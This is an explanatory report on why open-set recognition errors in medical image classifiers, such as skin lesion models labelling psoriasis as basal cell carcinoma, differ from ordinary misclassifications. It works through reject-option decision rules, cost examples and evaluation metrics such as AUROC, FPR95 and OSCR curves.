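# Why open-set recognition errors are costly in medical image analysis, and how they differ from ordinary errors

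## What an open-set error is

A medical image classifier is a program that assigns a diagnosis to an image, such as a photograph of a skin lesion, a scan of a retina or a chest X-ray. It learns a fixed list of diagnoses from labelled examples, and a conventional classifier can only answer with a diagnosis from that list. An open-set error occurs when the image shows something that isn't on the list and the classifier still gives it a label from the list, which must be wrong.

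In 2019 the International Skin Imaging Collaboration ran a contest for classifiers that learned to recognise eight diagnoses from skin images: melanoma, ordinary moles (naevi), basal cell carcinoma, squamous cell carcinoma, actinic keratosis, benign keratosis, dermatofibroma and vascular lesions. Combalia, Codella and colleagues (2022), in *Validation of artificial intelligence prediction models for skin cancer diagnosis*, analysed how the 25 best algorithms classified images of inflammatory diseases such as psoriasis and eczema, which were not among the eight. On average the algorithms labelled 36% of these images basal cell carcinoma, a skin cancer, probably because both tend to be pink. The contest offered a ninth answer for diagnoses outside the training data, but the algorithms chose it for only about one inflammatory image in ten.

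### Why the classifier has to pick something

A neural network classifier works in stages. The image enters as a grid of pixel values. Successive layers combine those values into a long list of numbers that summarise features of the picture, and a last layer takes weighted sums of that list to produce one score for each diagnosis. Eight diagnoses give eight scores, *z*₁ to *z*₈, which can be of any size, positive or negative. A formula called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities:

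*p*ₖ = exp(*z*ₖ) / [exp(*z*₁) + exp(*z*₂) + … + exp(*z*₈)]

Dividing by the total makes the eight probabilities add up to one, and the classifier outputs the diagnosis with the largest probability. The total has no term for "none of these", so that answer cannot receive any probability. The largest of the eight probabilities is always at least one eighth, however strange the image is.

Softmax also discards the overall level of the scores, which would have helped. Sun and Dong (2023) note in *A Survey on Open-Set Image Recognition* that its output stays the same when every score shifts by the same amount. If basal cell carcinoma scores 5 and the other seven diagnoses each score 1, softmax gives basal cell carcinoma a probability of 0.89. If the scores are −5 and −9 instead, the image is a much weaker match for every diagnosis, but basal cell carcinoma still gets 0.89.

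A system could withhold the diagnosis whenever its top probability is low. In *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, Bendale and Boult (2015) tested this approach on general photographs and found that it helped somewhat, but that only a small fraction of unknown inputs received low probabilities. They argue that such a threshold rejects uncertain predictions rather than unknown classes.

A classifier can label an unfamiliar object with great confidence because it learns boundaries between its known classes, and each class's region extends without limit on its side of the boundary. *A Survey on Open Set Recognition* (Mahdavi and Carvalho, 2021) gives the example of a classifier that separates bicycles from aeroplanes. If an unfamiliar object falls between the two classes, the classifier labels it with low confidence. If the object falls far out on the aeroplane side, where there are no training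 pictures, the classifier labels it "aeroplane" with great confidence, because confidence grows with distance from the boundary. The example uses a support vector machine, an older type of classifier, but the last layer of a neural network divides its feature space in much the same way.

The formal theory, which Mahdavi and Carvalho credit to Scheirer and colleagues, quantifies this problem as "open space risk". For any one class, this is the share of the region the classifier would assign to it that lies far from every training example. Open-set recognition tries to keep this risk small while still telling the known classes apart. These aims conflict, because a classifier that assigns very little space to the known classes will reject unusual examples of diseases it has learned.

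### Three errors

A known class is a disease or other category that the classifier was trained to label. *Evaluation of Various Open-Set Medical Imaging Tasks with Deep Neural Networks* (Ge and Wang, 2021) defines the unknown classes as all conditions other than the known ones. A condition familiar to every dermatologist, such as psoriasis, is still unknown if the classifier was not trained to label it. An unknown class also need not be a disease. The images that Combalia and colleagues used from classes absent in training included scars and normal variations in pigment.

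An open-set classifier can also answer "unknown". In the usual design, it computes a score for the best-matching known class, names that class if the score clears a rejection threshold, and otherwise answers "unknown". *Mixed-Prior Decision Risk for Calibrated Uncertainty Estimation in Open-Set Recognition* (Erlygin, Proskura and Zaytsev, 2026) calls the three possible mistakes misidentification, false rejection and false acceptance. The table uses the plainer name "ordinary error" for misidentification.

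| Error | What the image shows | What the classifier answers | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary error | A known class | A different known class | Melanoma labelled as a mole |
| False rejection | A known class | "Unknown" | Melanoma labelled "unknown" |
| Open-set error (false acceptance) | An unknown class | A known class | Psoriasis labelled as basal cell carcinoma |

A closed-set classifier, which cannot answer "unknown", never makes a false rejection but makes an open-set error on every unknown image. Its accuracy on these images is therefore zero, however well it separates the eight diagnoses it learned. An open-set classifier can make both kinds of error, and the balance between them depends on its threshold. Raising the threshold turns some open-set errors into correct rejections, but it also turns some correct diagnoses into false rejections. A few ordinary errors become false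 rejections too, which may be an improvement. The best threshold depends on how much each kind of error harms the patient.

The phrase "false positive" can have opposite meanings in the original papers. Ge and Wang treat the known classes as positive, so their false positive is an unknown disease that the classifier accepted as a known one. Yu and Shi (2023), in *Centralized Space Learning for open-set computer-aided diagnosis*, treat the unknown as positive, so their false positive is a known disease that the classifier rejected as unknown. Doctors use the phrase in a third sense, for a finding of disease in a patient who does not have it, and psoriasis labelled as carcinoma is also a false positive in that sense. To avoid confusion, this report calls an open-set error a "false acceptance" from here on.

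### Near and far unknowns

Some unknown images look very much like the training images (near unknowns), and others look nothing like them (far unknowns). Roy, Ren and colleagues (2021) make this distinction for skin classifiers in *Does Your Dermatology Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?* A skin disease the classifier wasn't trained on is a near unknown, and a picture that doesn't show skin is a far unknown.

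Ge and Wang divide the range more finely, into three scenarios. In the first, which they call "self-domain", the image is of the same kind as the training images but shows a disease the classifier was not trained on. For example, a classifier trained on melanoma and the two common carcinomas might be given an image of parapsoriasis guttata, a rare skin condition. They consider this scenario common in most medical uses of AI, and it can occur without anyone making a mistake.

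In Ge and Wang's "similar-domain" scenario, the image comes from another branch of medicine, as when a skin classifier receives a photograph of the retina. This can happen if an operator selects the wrong image type or a hospital keeps all its pictures on one badly organised system. Ge and Wang expected the similar colours of retinal photographs and close-up skin images to confuse the classifier. In the "different-domain" scenario, the image is not medical, for instance because a patient uploaded the wrong photograph to a screening service that no clinician supervises.

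In Ge and Wang's results, unknowns do not consistently get easier to reject as they get further from the training images. There are still good reasons to worry about near unknowns. Bendale and Boult observed that an unfamiliar species of shark may produce a pattern of scores too close to that of a familiar shark for their method to reject it. Chen, Xiao and Fang (2026), in *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns*, found on bird, aircraft and other general photographs that classifiers often accept near unknowns with high confidence, and that a stronger network can make the problem worse. They did not test medical images, but there too, as Ge and Wang point out, two different diseases can look much alike while two cases of the same disease look quite different.

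Errors on near unknowns are also harder for people to catch afterwards. A doctor who sees a photograph of a cat labelled "melanoma" will discard the result, but a report that labels psoriasis as basal cell carcinoma looks like any other.

### How open-set recognition relates to out-of-distribution detection

Much of the relevant research is published under the name out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, which means flagging inputs that differ from the training data in any way. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) dates the term to 2017 and places OOD detection in a single framework with open-set recognition and with anomaly, novelty and outlier detection. The last three look for unusual items and usually don't have to sort the normal ones into classes, while an open-set classifier has to do both.

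Inputs can differ from the training data in two ways, which Sun and Dong call semantic shift and covariate shift. Under semantic shift the class is new, as with psoriasis in the opening example. Under covariate shift the class is familiar but the picture looks different, perhaps because a clinic has bought a new camera. The distinction changes what counts as a correct output. If an OOD detector flags a melanoma photographed with the new camera, it has worked as intended. If an open-set classifier labels the same picture "unknown", it has made a false rejection, because melanoma is one of its known classes. Ge and Wang's classifier made this error when it rejected blurred and dim photographs of the retina that showed known conditions.

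Researchers disagree about how different the two fields are. The survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) limits open-set recognition to new classes within the same domain, which would exclude the cat. Another survey, *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* (2024), attributes the main difference to how researchers set up their benchmarks. A paper on classifying epileptic seizures from brain recordings, *A Benchmark Protocol and Fairness Analysis Towards Open-Set EEG Seizure Type Classification* (2026), also describes substantial overlap between the two in practice.

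In medical imaging, the term a paper uses for its task is a poor guide to whether it studies open-set recognition. Roy and colleagues describe their work as OOD detection, but they try to detect skin diseases the model wasn't trained on, which is open-set recognition. A study measures open-set recognition only if it tests the model on images from unknown classes. A study that changes only the camera or the hospital measures something else.

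### Why there will always be unknown diseases

Training on every disease to eliminate open-set errors is impractical. Ge and Wang count more than 600 identified diseases of the nervous system and hundreds of skin conditions, but the largest public collection of skin images when they wrote in 2021 covered only eight conditions.

Roy and colleagues describe an earlier system that could distinguish 26 of the most common skin conditions, which made up about 80% of the cases in a set of remote dermatology consultations. Hundreds of rarer conditions made up the remaining 20%. Roy and colleagues used 14,427 of these cases, from 17 sites in California and Hawaii, and found 199 conditions with too few examples to train on, some of which appeared only once. In such a caseload, a closed-set classifier with those 26 labels would inevitably mislabel about one case in five, in addition to any ordinary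 errors it made.

Collecting more images is of limited help, because most of the extra images show common conditions. More than half of the 25,331 training images in the 2019 contest show moles, and two of the eight trained classes, dermatofibroma and vascular lesions, have fewer than 300 images each, according to *Adaptive class rebalancing and spatial-aware metadata fusion for long-tailed skin lesion classification*. Yu and Shi assembled a set of 17 kinds of lesion from the same archive, with between one and 1,000 images of each, and kept only the six largest categories as known classes. Techniques for learning from a handful of examples still need some examples of each condition, and Roy and colleagues cite earlier work in which these techniques brought no significant improvement on rare skin conditions.

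Aditya, Kumar and Shigwan (2026), in *UCDSC*, point to further obstacles specific to medical data: ethical and legal limits on sharing patient images, the time and money that expert labelling takes, and emerging diseases, for which no archive could have held examples when the classifier was trained.

A simpler approach is to add a catch-all class called "other" and fill it with whatever rare cases are available. Bendale and Boult call such cases "known unknowns", and a classifier can learn to set them aside. The harder cases are the "unknown unknowns", conditions that nobody thought to include or had any pictures of. Only experiments can show whether training on known unknowns teaches a classifier to reject unknown unknowns.

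## How mislabelling an unknown disease differs from an ordinary error

A false acceptance is an open-set error in which a classifier gives a known label to a disease that isn't on its list. For the people who build and run the classifier, such an error is harder to correct, count and train away than an ordinary one. A patient with the wrong diagnosis has no reason to care whether the right one was on the list. There is much less evidence on whether false acceptances also do patients more harm than ordinary errors.

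### No second guess can be right

Some diagnostic tools show a ranked list of diagnoses instead of a single one. After an ordinary error, the correct diagnosis is still on the list. If a classifier gives a melanoma a 0.55 probability of being a mole and 0.40 of being a melanoma, its top label is wrong, but a doctor who sees the 0.40 will probably take a biopsy. But if the patient has psoriasis and the classifier has learned only the eight diagnoses of the 2019 contest, all eight diagnoses on the list are wrong.

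A closed-set classifier's probabilities can also mislead, because they are conditional on the patient having one of the diseases it learned. Suppose a classifier has learned eight diagnoses and, of all the patients whose skin looks like a particular image, 80% have a disease it never learned, 18% have basal cell carcinoma and 2% have one of the other seven diagnoses. Even if it had learned its eight classes perfectly, it would report basal cell carcinoma with a probability of 0.90, because 18 is 90% of 20, when the true probability is 0.18.

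*Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which a system that rejects low-confidence images can go badly wrong. All the known classes are equally likely, so with eight classes the top probability is one eighth whether the chance of an unknown disease is 1% or 99%. Any fixed threshold therefore gives the same answer in both cases.

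A list of wrong diagnoses can still lead to the right care. If a patient has a skin cancer that isn't on the list and the classifier suggests melanoma, the doctor takes a biopsy and a pathologist can identify the cancer. After an ordinary error, the correct diagnosis is on the list, but it is unlikely to help if it ranks seventh with a probability of 0.01.

### Validation data contain no unknowns

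Developers estimate how often a classifier makes ordinary errors by testing it on labelled images held back from training, called a validation set. If it gets 250 of 1,000 images wrong, its error rate is about 25%, give or take three percentage points. All of these images show known classes, so none can produce a false acceptance. A larger set of such images would make the estimate more precise, but it still could not be used to measure the false acceptance rate.

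Franc, Paplham and Prusa (2024), in *SCOD*, proved that a better learning algorithm can't fully make up for the lack of data on unknown classes. If an algorithm has at least two different rejection rules to choose from, no number of images of known classes can ensure that it comes close to the best possible combination of classifier and rejection rule for every distribution of known and unknown images. For example, two clinics might treat the same eight known diseases and so supply identical training images, while the unlisted diseases look like moles in one clinic and like carcinomas in the other. The clinics need different rejection rules, but images of the known diseases alone can't show which rule an algorithm should use.

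This is a worst-case result, and other theoretical work is less pessimistic. Fang, Li and Liu (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, also prove several impossibility theorems, but they note that some of the conditions may not hold in practice. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, use a weaker standard of success, which roughly means that the number of training examples needed can vary from problem to problem. Under this standard, several of the negative results become positive. Rejecting unknown diseases may therefore be possible, but it requires either images of some unknown diseases or an assumption about what they look like, which can't be tested on a validation set of known diseases.

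Developers can test a model on diseases that it has no label for, as Roy and colleagues did with 65 rare skin conditions that they kept out of training. This gives a real error rate, but only for those 65 conditions. Ordinary errors have a milder version of this problem, since a validation set from one hospital may understate the error rate at another. The second hospital can fix this by labelling a sample of its own images. For unknown diseases, someone has to find the cases first, and no collection will include every disease the model could meet.

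### More images of known diseases may not help

Ordinary errors usually become rarer as the training set grows, because the classifier places the boundary between, say, moles and melanomas more accurately. But a closed-set classifier mislabels every image of an unknown disease, no matter how many examples of the known classes it was trained on.

Yu and Shi cite a finding by Vaze and colleagues that classifiers with higher accuracy on known classes also tend to be better at detecting unknown ones. If so, more data on known diseases could indirectly help an open-set classifier. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that this benefit is limited. Many rejection methods rely on the classifier's uncertainty, or on how far an image lies from the training images in the classifier's feature space. Neither measures whether the disease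 is unknown. A mole that resembles a melanoma makes the classifier uncertain although both classes are known, and an unusual melanoma may lie far from other melanomas. According to Li and colleagues, this mismatch remains even with larger models, larger training sets or outlier exposure (training with examples of some outlier classes).

The two findings are compatible. Accuracy and rejection could improve together until the only errors left come from diseases that really do look alike. If a patch of psoriasis and a carcinoma look the same in a photograph, training on another 10,000 images of carcinoma won't help a model tell them apart. Adding as many images of psoriasis might, but psoriasis would then be a known class.

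### The formula for open space risk

Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues, in *Toward Open Set Recognition* (2013), gave the formula for open space risk. Let x be the list of numbers that describes an image. Let f(x) equal 1 wherever the classifier would assign the class in question, and 0 everywhere else. O is the part of that assigned region far from any training example, and S is a large ball that contains both O and the training examples of the class. Then

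R_O(f) = [∫ f(x) dx over O] / [∫ f(x) dx over S]

The risk is the volume of unfamiliar space that gets the label, divided by the total volume that gets it. In a simple case with two features, all the training examples of a class fall in a circle of radius 1, and S is a circle of radius 10. A straight boundary through the middle of S gives the class an area of 50π, of which only π is near the training examples, so the risk is 49/50, or 0.98. If the classifier assigned the class only within a radius of 2 around those examples, the area would shrink to 4π and the risk to 0.75.

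Scheirer and colleagues balance this risk against accuracy on the known classes by minimising R_O(f) + λR_E(f), where R_E is the error on the training data and λ sets the weight of that error. *Open Set Recognition for Random Forest* (2024) extends the definition to several classes by combining the unfamiliar space assigned to each class.

The formula is of limited use for comparing harms. As Scheirer and colleagues point out, it includes no loss function (a measure of how bad each kind of mistake is) and no information about how common each class is or where its images fall. So a region where no patient's image will ever fall counts as much as an equally large region full of psoriasis images, and labelling an unlisted cancer "mole" adds no more to the risk than labelling a scar "mole". Scheirer and colleagues say more detailed versions are possible but would need further assumptions, because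 nobody knows how common the unknown classes are.

Volume also grows very quickly with radius when there are many features. Roy and colleagues' classifier summarises each case in 512 numbers. In 512 dimensions, a ball with a radius 1% larger than the training region's has more than 99% of its volume outside that region. A boundary that fits the training data tightly can therefore still have an open space risk above 0.99.

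### Harm runs in both directions

The harm a wrong label does to a patient depends on how much the care it prompts differs from the care the patient needs. The table gives examples for a classifier with the eight labels of the 2019 contest, which do not include Merkel cell carcinoma, a rare and aggressive skin cancer.

| Patient's condition | Label | Kind of error | Likely result if the doctor follows the label |
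|---|---|---|---|
| Psoriasis | Basal cell carcinoma | False acceptance | Needless biopsy, and later treatment for the psoriasis |
| Merkel cell carcinoma | Vascular lesion | False acceptance | Missed cancer |
| Merkel cell carcinoma | Melanoma | False acceptance | Biopsy, which can reveal the cancer |
| Mole | Melanoma | Ordinary error | Needless biopsy |
| Melanoma | Mole | Ordinary error | Missed cancer |

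Both kinds of error can lead to a needless biopsy or a missed cancer, so knowing that a disease was unlisted isn't enough to judge how harmful the mistake was. In the third row, a false acceptance does little harm because the wrong label happens to lead to roughly the right care.

Needless biopsies could be common, since the 25 best algorithms in the 2019 contest labelled as malignant 47.1% of the images from categories they weren't trained on. Roy and colleagues provide some indirect evidence about missed disease. In their study, dermatologists rated each of the 65 unlisted conditions in the test set by the worst that could happen without treatment. Of the 937 cases, 64 involved high-risk conditions, which could cause death, life-threatening injury or permanent impairment. Another 296 were medium-risk, and 577 were low-risk, with temporary discomfort as the worst outcome.

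On these ratings, about 7% of the unlisted cases could have ended very badly if a wrong label had led to no treatment. That probably overstates the danger, because the ratings assume the worst case: urticaria (hives), for example, counts as high-risk because it has a small chance of being fatal. Determining whether false acceptances are worse than ordinary errors would also require a similar count for the known diseases.

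Yu and Shi make the much stronger claim that diagnosing diseases absent from the training data as known ones "will cause serious medical accidents". The mechanism they give, delayed treatment, is plausible, but their experiments measure how well a classifier separates known from unknown images, not what happens to patients.

### Rare subtypes inside a known label

Some melanomas, called amelanotic, have little or no pigment and look pink instead of brown. If a training set contains many melanomas but no amelanotic ones, and the classifier labels an amelanotic melanoma "vascular lesion", is that an ordinary error or a false acceptance?

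When a classifier trained without amelanotic melanomas mislabels one, the error is ordinary by definition, because melanoma is a known class. The classifier's second choice could still be correct, and collecting more melanoma images would eventually help, since some would be amelanotic. But the cause is the same as for an unknown disease, because the training data contained no similar images. A validation set that also lacks amelanotic melanomas would not reveal the problem.

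A case like this also shows a weakness in how researchers score rejection. If the classifier labels it "unknown", they count a false rejection, although sending the patient to a dermatologist may be the best thing the classifier could do. Scheirer and colleagues avoid the issue by assuming that no class is nested inside another, but many diseases have subtypes.

A classifier can also name a disease correctly and still point towards the wrong treatment. Doctors can treat some superficial basal cell carcinomas with a cream, but an infiltrative one usually needs surgery, and a classifier with a single label for both doesn't distinguish them. Whether a result counts as an ordinary error, an open-set error or no error therefore depends partly on how finely the developers divided their labels, but the harm to the patient doesn't. This is a reason to weight errors by the care a patient misses and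 not by their technical name.

### Chow's rule for when to withhold a diagnosis

Refusing to answer also has drawbacks, such as an extra appointment or a longer wait. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described the best way to balance errors against rejections when every input belongs to a known class. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives the modern form of the rule, in which a wrong label has a penalty of 1, a rejection has a penalty of c, and the classifier should reject when its top probability is at most 1 − c.

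If a wrong diagnosis has a loss of 1 and the top probability is p, naming the most probable diagnosis has an expected loss of 1 − p. Rejecting the case has a loss of c, and the rule picks the option with the smaller loss. If rejecting a case is half as bad as getting it wrong, the classifier should name a diagnosis whenever p is above 0.5. If rejection is a tenth as bad, p has to be above 0.9. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) generalizes the rule to mistakes with different losses, so that calling a melanoma a mole can count for more than the reverse.

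*Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule is no longer the best one when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. Mahdavi and Carvalho observe that the rule deals only with ambiguity between known classes, which is the larger limitation here.

To account for unknown diseases, let P be the probability that the patient has a known disease, and let p be the probability that the top diagnosis is correct if they do. Let c_w be the cost of an ordinary error, c_o the cost of a false acceptance and c_r the cost of a false rejection. Correct answers, including a correct "unknown", have zero cost.

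If the classifier names its top diagnosis, it can be wrong in two ways. The patient has a different known disease with probability P(1 − p), or an unknown disease with probability 1 − P. If the classifier answers "unknown", it is wrong only when the disease is known, which has probability P. So it should name the diagnosis when

P(1 − p)c_w + (1 − P)c_o ≤ P·c_r

If P is 1, the term for unknown diseases disappears and Chow's rule is left. Otherwise, as long as c_r is at least (1 − p)c_w, the rule sets a minimum value for P:

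P ≥ c_o / [c_o + c_r − (1 − p)c_w]

Let P be the probability that a patient's disease is one the classifier knows, and p the probability that its top diagnosis is right if so. Suppose p = 0.9, the penalty is 1 for either mislabelling a known disease or giving an unknown disease a known label (a false acceptance), and the penalty for rejecting a known disease is 0.5. The classifier should then answer only if P is at least 1/1.4, or 0.714. If the penalty for a false acceptance is 5, the minimum rises to 5/5.4, or 0.926. Ambiguity between the known diseases also raises the minimum. With p = 0.6 and the original penalties, it is 0.909.

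Narasimhan et al. and Franc et al. derived decision rules with the same structure. Both depend on how ambiguous the image is among the known classes and on how much more common such images are among unknown classes than among known ones. A system that uses only its top probability accounts only for the ambiguity.

### Why P is hard to know

P can be worked out with Bayes' theorem. Let π be the share of all patients who have a known disease. Let k be how common images like this one are among those patients, and u how common they are among patients with unknown diseases. Then

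P = πk / [πk + (1 − π)u]

Developers can estimate k from the training images, but those images contain no information about u. Developers also rarely know π, which varies from place to place. A clinic that checks moles will see fewer unlisted diseases than a general practice that sees every kind of rash. Franc and colleagues describe the share of unknowns as "unknown and often non-stationary", meaning that it often changes over time too.

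The share of a clinic's patients who have known diseases can change what the same classifier should do with the same image. Suppose an image is four times as common among patients with known diseases as among the rest, a false acceptance costs 5, and p and the other costs are as before. If 80% of the clinic's patients have known diseases, P is 0.94 and the classifier should answer. If only 70% do, P is 0.90 and it should reject the image.

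Franc and colleagues suggest estimating the missing quantities from unlabelled images that the system records during normal use, which include both known and unknown classes. A second classifier learns to distinguish these images from the original training images, and the kinds of image that are more common in normal use than in training are likely to be unknowns. In experiments that included ImageNet, a large collection of general photographs, this method did better than existing ones. But it assumes that known diseases look the same in use as they did in training. If a clinic buys a new camera, its images of ordinary melanomas will also look different from the training images, and the method will tend to treat them as unknown.

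### Do unknown diseases cost more per error?

Applying the rule requires a value for c_o, but published values are hard to find. Roy and colleagues chose theirs to estimate how their skin classifier might affect patients and doctors.

| | Classifier names a known disease | Classifier abstains |
|---|---|---|
| Patient has a known disease | 0 if correct, 1 if wrong | 0.5 |
| Patient has an unknown disease | 1 | 0 |

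Roy and colleagues set a penalty of 1 for any wrong label, because such mistakes can erode users' trust, and 0.5 for a false rejection, because a user who gets no answer can look for help elsewhere. Their matrix penalises ordinary errors and false acceptances equally, which is evidence against the claim that errors on unknown diseases are more harmful. The evidence is not very strong, because they call the numbers "qualitative approximations". A dermatologist checked the numbers, but nobody derived them from patient outcomes.

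With these penalties, their final system did best at a threshold that rejected 92% of the unlisted cases. That threshold may be too strict for ordinary use, because unlisted diseases made up 44% of the test cases, compared with about 20% in the consultations the images came from. When unlisted cases are rarer, false rejections make up more of the total penalty, so a looser threshold would probably do better.

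There is a serious argument for setting c_o higher than c_w. After an ordinary error, the doctor may still recognise the disease if it is common, or find it second on the classifier's list. An unlisted disease is often rare, so the doctor may never have seen a case, and it cannot appear on the list. The mistake may also recur. If an unlisted disease reliably resembles a mole, one patient after another will go home with the same wrong label, and the validation results will not show the problem. If the disease is dangerous, each delay in diagnosis could do serious harm.

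If most unlisted conditions are mild, the average false acceptance could easily do less harm than the average ordinary error, even though the worst ones are terrible. Developers tend to include diseases that are common or dangerous in their labels. The 2019 list includes melanoma, basal cell carcinoma and squamous cell carcinoma, so the most familiar ways to miss a skin cancer are ordinary errors. Unlisted conditions include some rare cancers, but also psoriasis, eczema and scars.

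The second argument fits the risk ratings somewhat better, since most of the unlisted cases were low-risk. But it predicts only the average for a particular list of labels. A classifier that covers only harmless rashes would leave every cancer unlisted, and its false acceptances could do far more harm than its ordinary errors. There is no good reason to expect one value of c_o to suit every system.

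### An example with 1,000 patients

The number of unknown cases can matter as much as the penalty for each one. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, a classifier correctly labels about 75% of those with known diseases. Its developers add a rejector that catches 60% of the unknown cases but also wrongly rejects 10% of the known ones, whether or not the classifier would have labelled them correctly. The penalty is 1 for a wrong label and 0.5 for a false rejection, except that a false acceptance has a penalty of 5 in the last column.

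| | 200 unknowns, c_o = 1 | 20 unknowns, c_o = 1 | 20 unknowns, c_o = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Without the rejector** | | | |
| Ordinary errors | 200 | 245 | 245 |
| False acceptances | 200 | 20 | 100 |
| Total cost | 400 | 265 | 345 |
| **With the rejector** | | | |
| Ordinary errors | 180 | 220.5 | 220.5 |
| False rejections | 40 | 49 | 49 |
| False acceptances | 80 | 8 | 40 |
| Total cost | 300 | 277.5 | 309.5 |

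With 200 unknowns, roughly the share in the consultations that Roy and colleagues used, the rejector cuts the total cost by a quarter, even though a false acceptance costs no more than an ordinary error. A hospital with this many unlisted cases can therefore decide that rejection is worthwhile without settling the dispute about c_o.

With 20 unknowns, the same rejector raises the total penalty unless false acceptances are penalised more heavily. It prevents 12 false acceptances but rejects 98 patients with known diseases, about three quarters of whom would have received the right diagnosis. Rejecting a patient who would have been diagnosed correctly adds 0.5 to the total, while rejecting one who would have been misdiagnosed subtracts 0.5, so the false rejections add 24.5 overall. The rejector breaks even if the penalty for each false acceptance is slightly more than 2. If false acceptances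 and ordinary misdiagnoses carry the same penalty, it breaks even when unknowns make up 4% of patients.

The example assumes that the rejector turns away correct and incorrect diagnoses at the same rate. This assumption is unfavourable to the rejector because, as Narasimhan and colleagues note, standard detectors tend to reject known cases that the classifier would have got wrong. With 20 unknowns and all errors weighted equally, the rejector would prevent as much harm as it caused if the classifier would have mislabelled about 38% of the known cases it turned away, instead of 25%.

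## How open-set errors are measured

In the example with 1,000 patients, the rejector rejected 60% of the unknown cases and 10% of the known ones. Researchers measure these rates for a real system by running it on test images that include unknown classes and comparing its outputs with the true diagnoses. They can summarise the results in several ways, and the same system can score well on one measure and poorly on another.

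The ten invented cases below are few enough to check by hand. The system compares each case's score, such as the top softmax probability, with a rejection threshold.

| Score | Patient's disease | Classifier's label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | Known | Correct |
| 0.90 | Known | Correct |
| 0.85 | Unknown | Wrong |
| 0.80 | Known | Correct |
| 0.70 | Known | Wrong |
| 0.60 | Unknown | Wrong |
| 0.50 | Unknown | Wrong |
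| 0.40 | Known | Correct |
| 0.30 | Unknown | Wrong |
| 0.20 | Unknown | Wrong |

At a threshold of 0.65, the system names a disease in the five highest-scoring cases and answers "unknown" in the rest. It accepts one of the five unknown cases, so its false acceptance rate is 20%. It rejects one of the five known cases, so its false rejection rate is also 20%. It labels three of the five known cases (60%) correctly. The known case that scored 0.70 is given the wrong disease, which is an ordinary error.

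### AUROC

The most common measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of known cases the system accepts against the share of unknown cases it accepts at each score threshold. AUROC equals the probability that a randomly chosen known case scores higher than a randomly chosen unknown one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect separation.

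Pairing each of the five known cases with each of the five unknown cases gives 25 pairs. The known cases at 0.95 and 0.90 score higher than all five unknowns, those at 0.80 and 0.70 score higher than four each, and the one at 0.40 scores higher than two. The known case therefore scores higher in 20 of the 25 pairs, so AUROC is 0.80.

The calculation never uses the classifier's labels. *Large-Scale Open-Set Classification Protocols for ImageNet* (2022) points out that AUROC measures only how well a system separates "known" from "unknown", so a system can score well and still confuse its known classes. The case at 0.70 contributes four of the 20 winning pairs even though its label is wrong. If the system had scored that case 0.10, it would have rejected it at almost any threshold, which is safer for the patient, but AUROC would have fallen to 0.64.

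AUROC also averages over every threshold, while a clinic uses one. In *Open Horizons*, Bhatti, Karakay and colleagues (2025) tested several scores on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, treating six of its ten classes as known. With the same image encoder, a score based on the classifier's raw outputs had an AUROC of 87.5%, and one based on distance from the training images had 87.7%. When they set each threshold to reject 95% of the unknown images, the first score wrongly rejected 38% of the known images and the second wrongly rejected 52%.

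### False positive rate at 95%

That second comparison uses the false positive rate at 95% true positive rate, or FPR95. Its meaning depends on whether a paper treats unknown or known cases as positive. Bhatti and colleagues treat unknown cases as positive, so their FPR95 is the share of known cases that the system rejects when it catches 95% of the unknowns. If known cases are positive, FPR95 is the share of unknown cases that the system accepts when it keeps 95% of the knowns.

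With only five cases of each kind, reaching 95% requires all five. To accept every known case, the threshold can be no higher than 0.40, which also accepts three of the five unknown cases, or 60%. To reject every unknown case, the threshold must be above 0.85, which also rejects three of the five known cases, or 60%. The two figures are equal by coincidence. If the highest-scoring unknown case had scored 0.92 instead of 0.85, the first figure would still be 60%, but the second would be 80%. If a paper reports an FPR95 without giving its convention, readers therefore can't tell which patients the errors affect.

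FPR95 is easier to interpret than AUROC because it describes a single threshold, but it can depend heavily on a few extreme cases. If the known case at 0.40 had scored 0.65, the share of unknowns accepted would fall from 60% to 20%. Like AUROC, FPR95 does not measure whether the accepted known cases have the right labels.

### The open-set classification rate curve

*Reducing Network Agnostophobia* (2018) introduced a curve that does take the labels into account, the open-set classification rate (OSCR) curve, adapted from a similar one in face recognition. It plots two quantities for each threshold θ:

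CCR(θ) = known cases with the correct label and a score of at least θ / all known cases

FPR(θ) = unknown cases with a score of at least θ / all unknown cases

CCR stands for correct classification rate, and FPR here is the false acceptance rate. The ten cases give these points on the curve:

| Threshold | False acceptance rate | Correct classification rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0% | 40% |
| 0.75 | 20% | 60% |
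| 0.65 | 20% | 60% |
| 0.40 | 60% | 80% |
| 0 | 100% | 80% |

In the last row the system rejects nothing, so the correct classification rate is the ordinary accuracy of the closed-set classifier. A reader can also choose a tolerable false acceptance rate and look up what share of known cases the system would diagnose correctly. If a clinic could tolerate no false acceptances, the system would correctly diagnose 40% of known cases. *Open Set Medical Diagnosis* (2019) compares diagnostic models at chosen false acceptance rates in this way.

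The curve doesn't distinguish a false rejection from an ordinary error. Thresholds of 0.65 and 0.75 give the same point, but the patient who scored 0.70 gets the wrong diagnosis at 0.65 and an answer of "unknown" at 0.75.

Many papers report only the area under the curve, which is 0.64 here. This is the share of the 25 pairs in which the known case has the correct label and outscores the unknown one. *OpenAUC* (2022) proposes another single number meant to reflect performance over the whole curve. *GHOST* (2025) also reports the area but warns that it shares many of AUROC's problems, because real systems don't operate at all thresholds at once.

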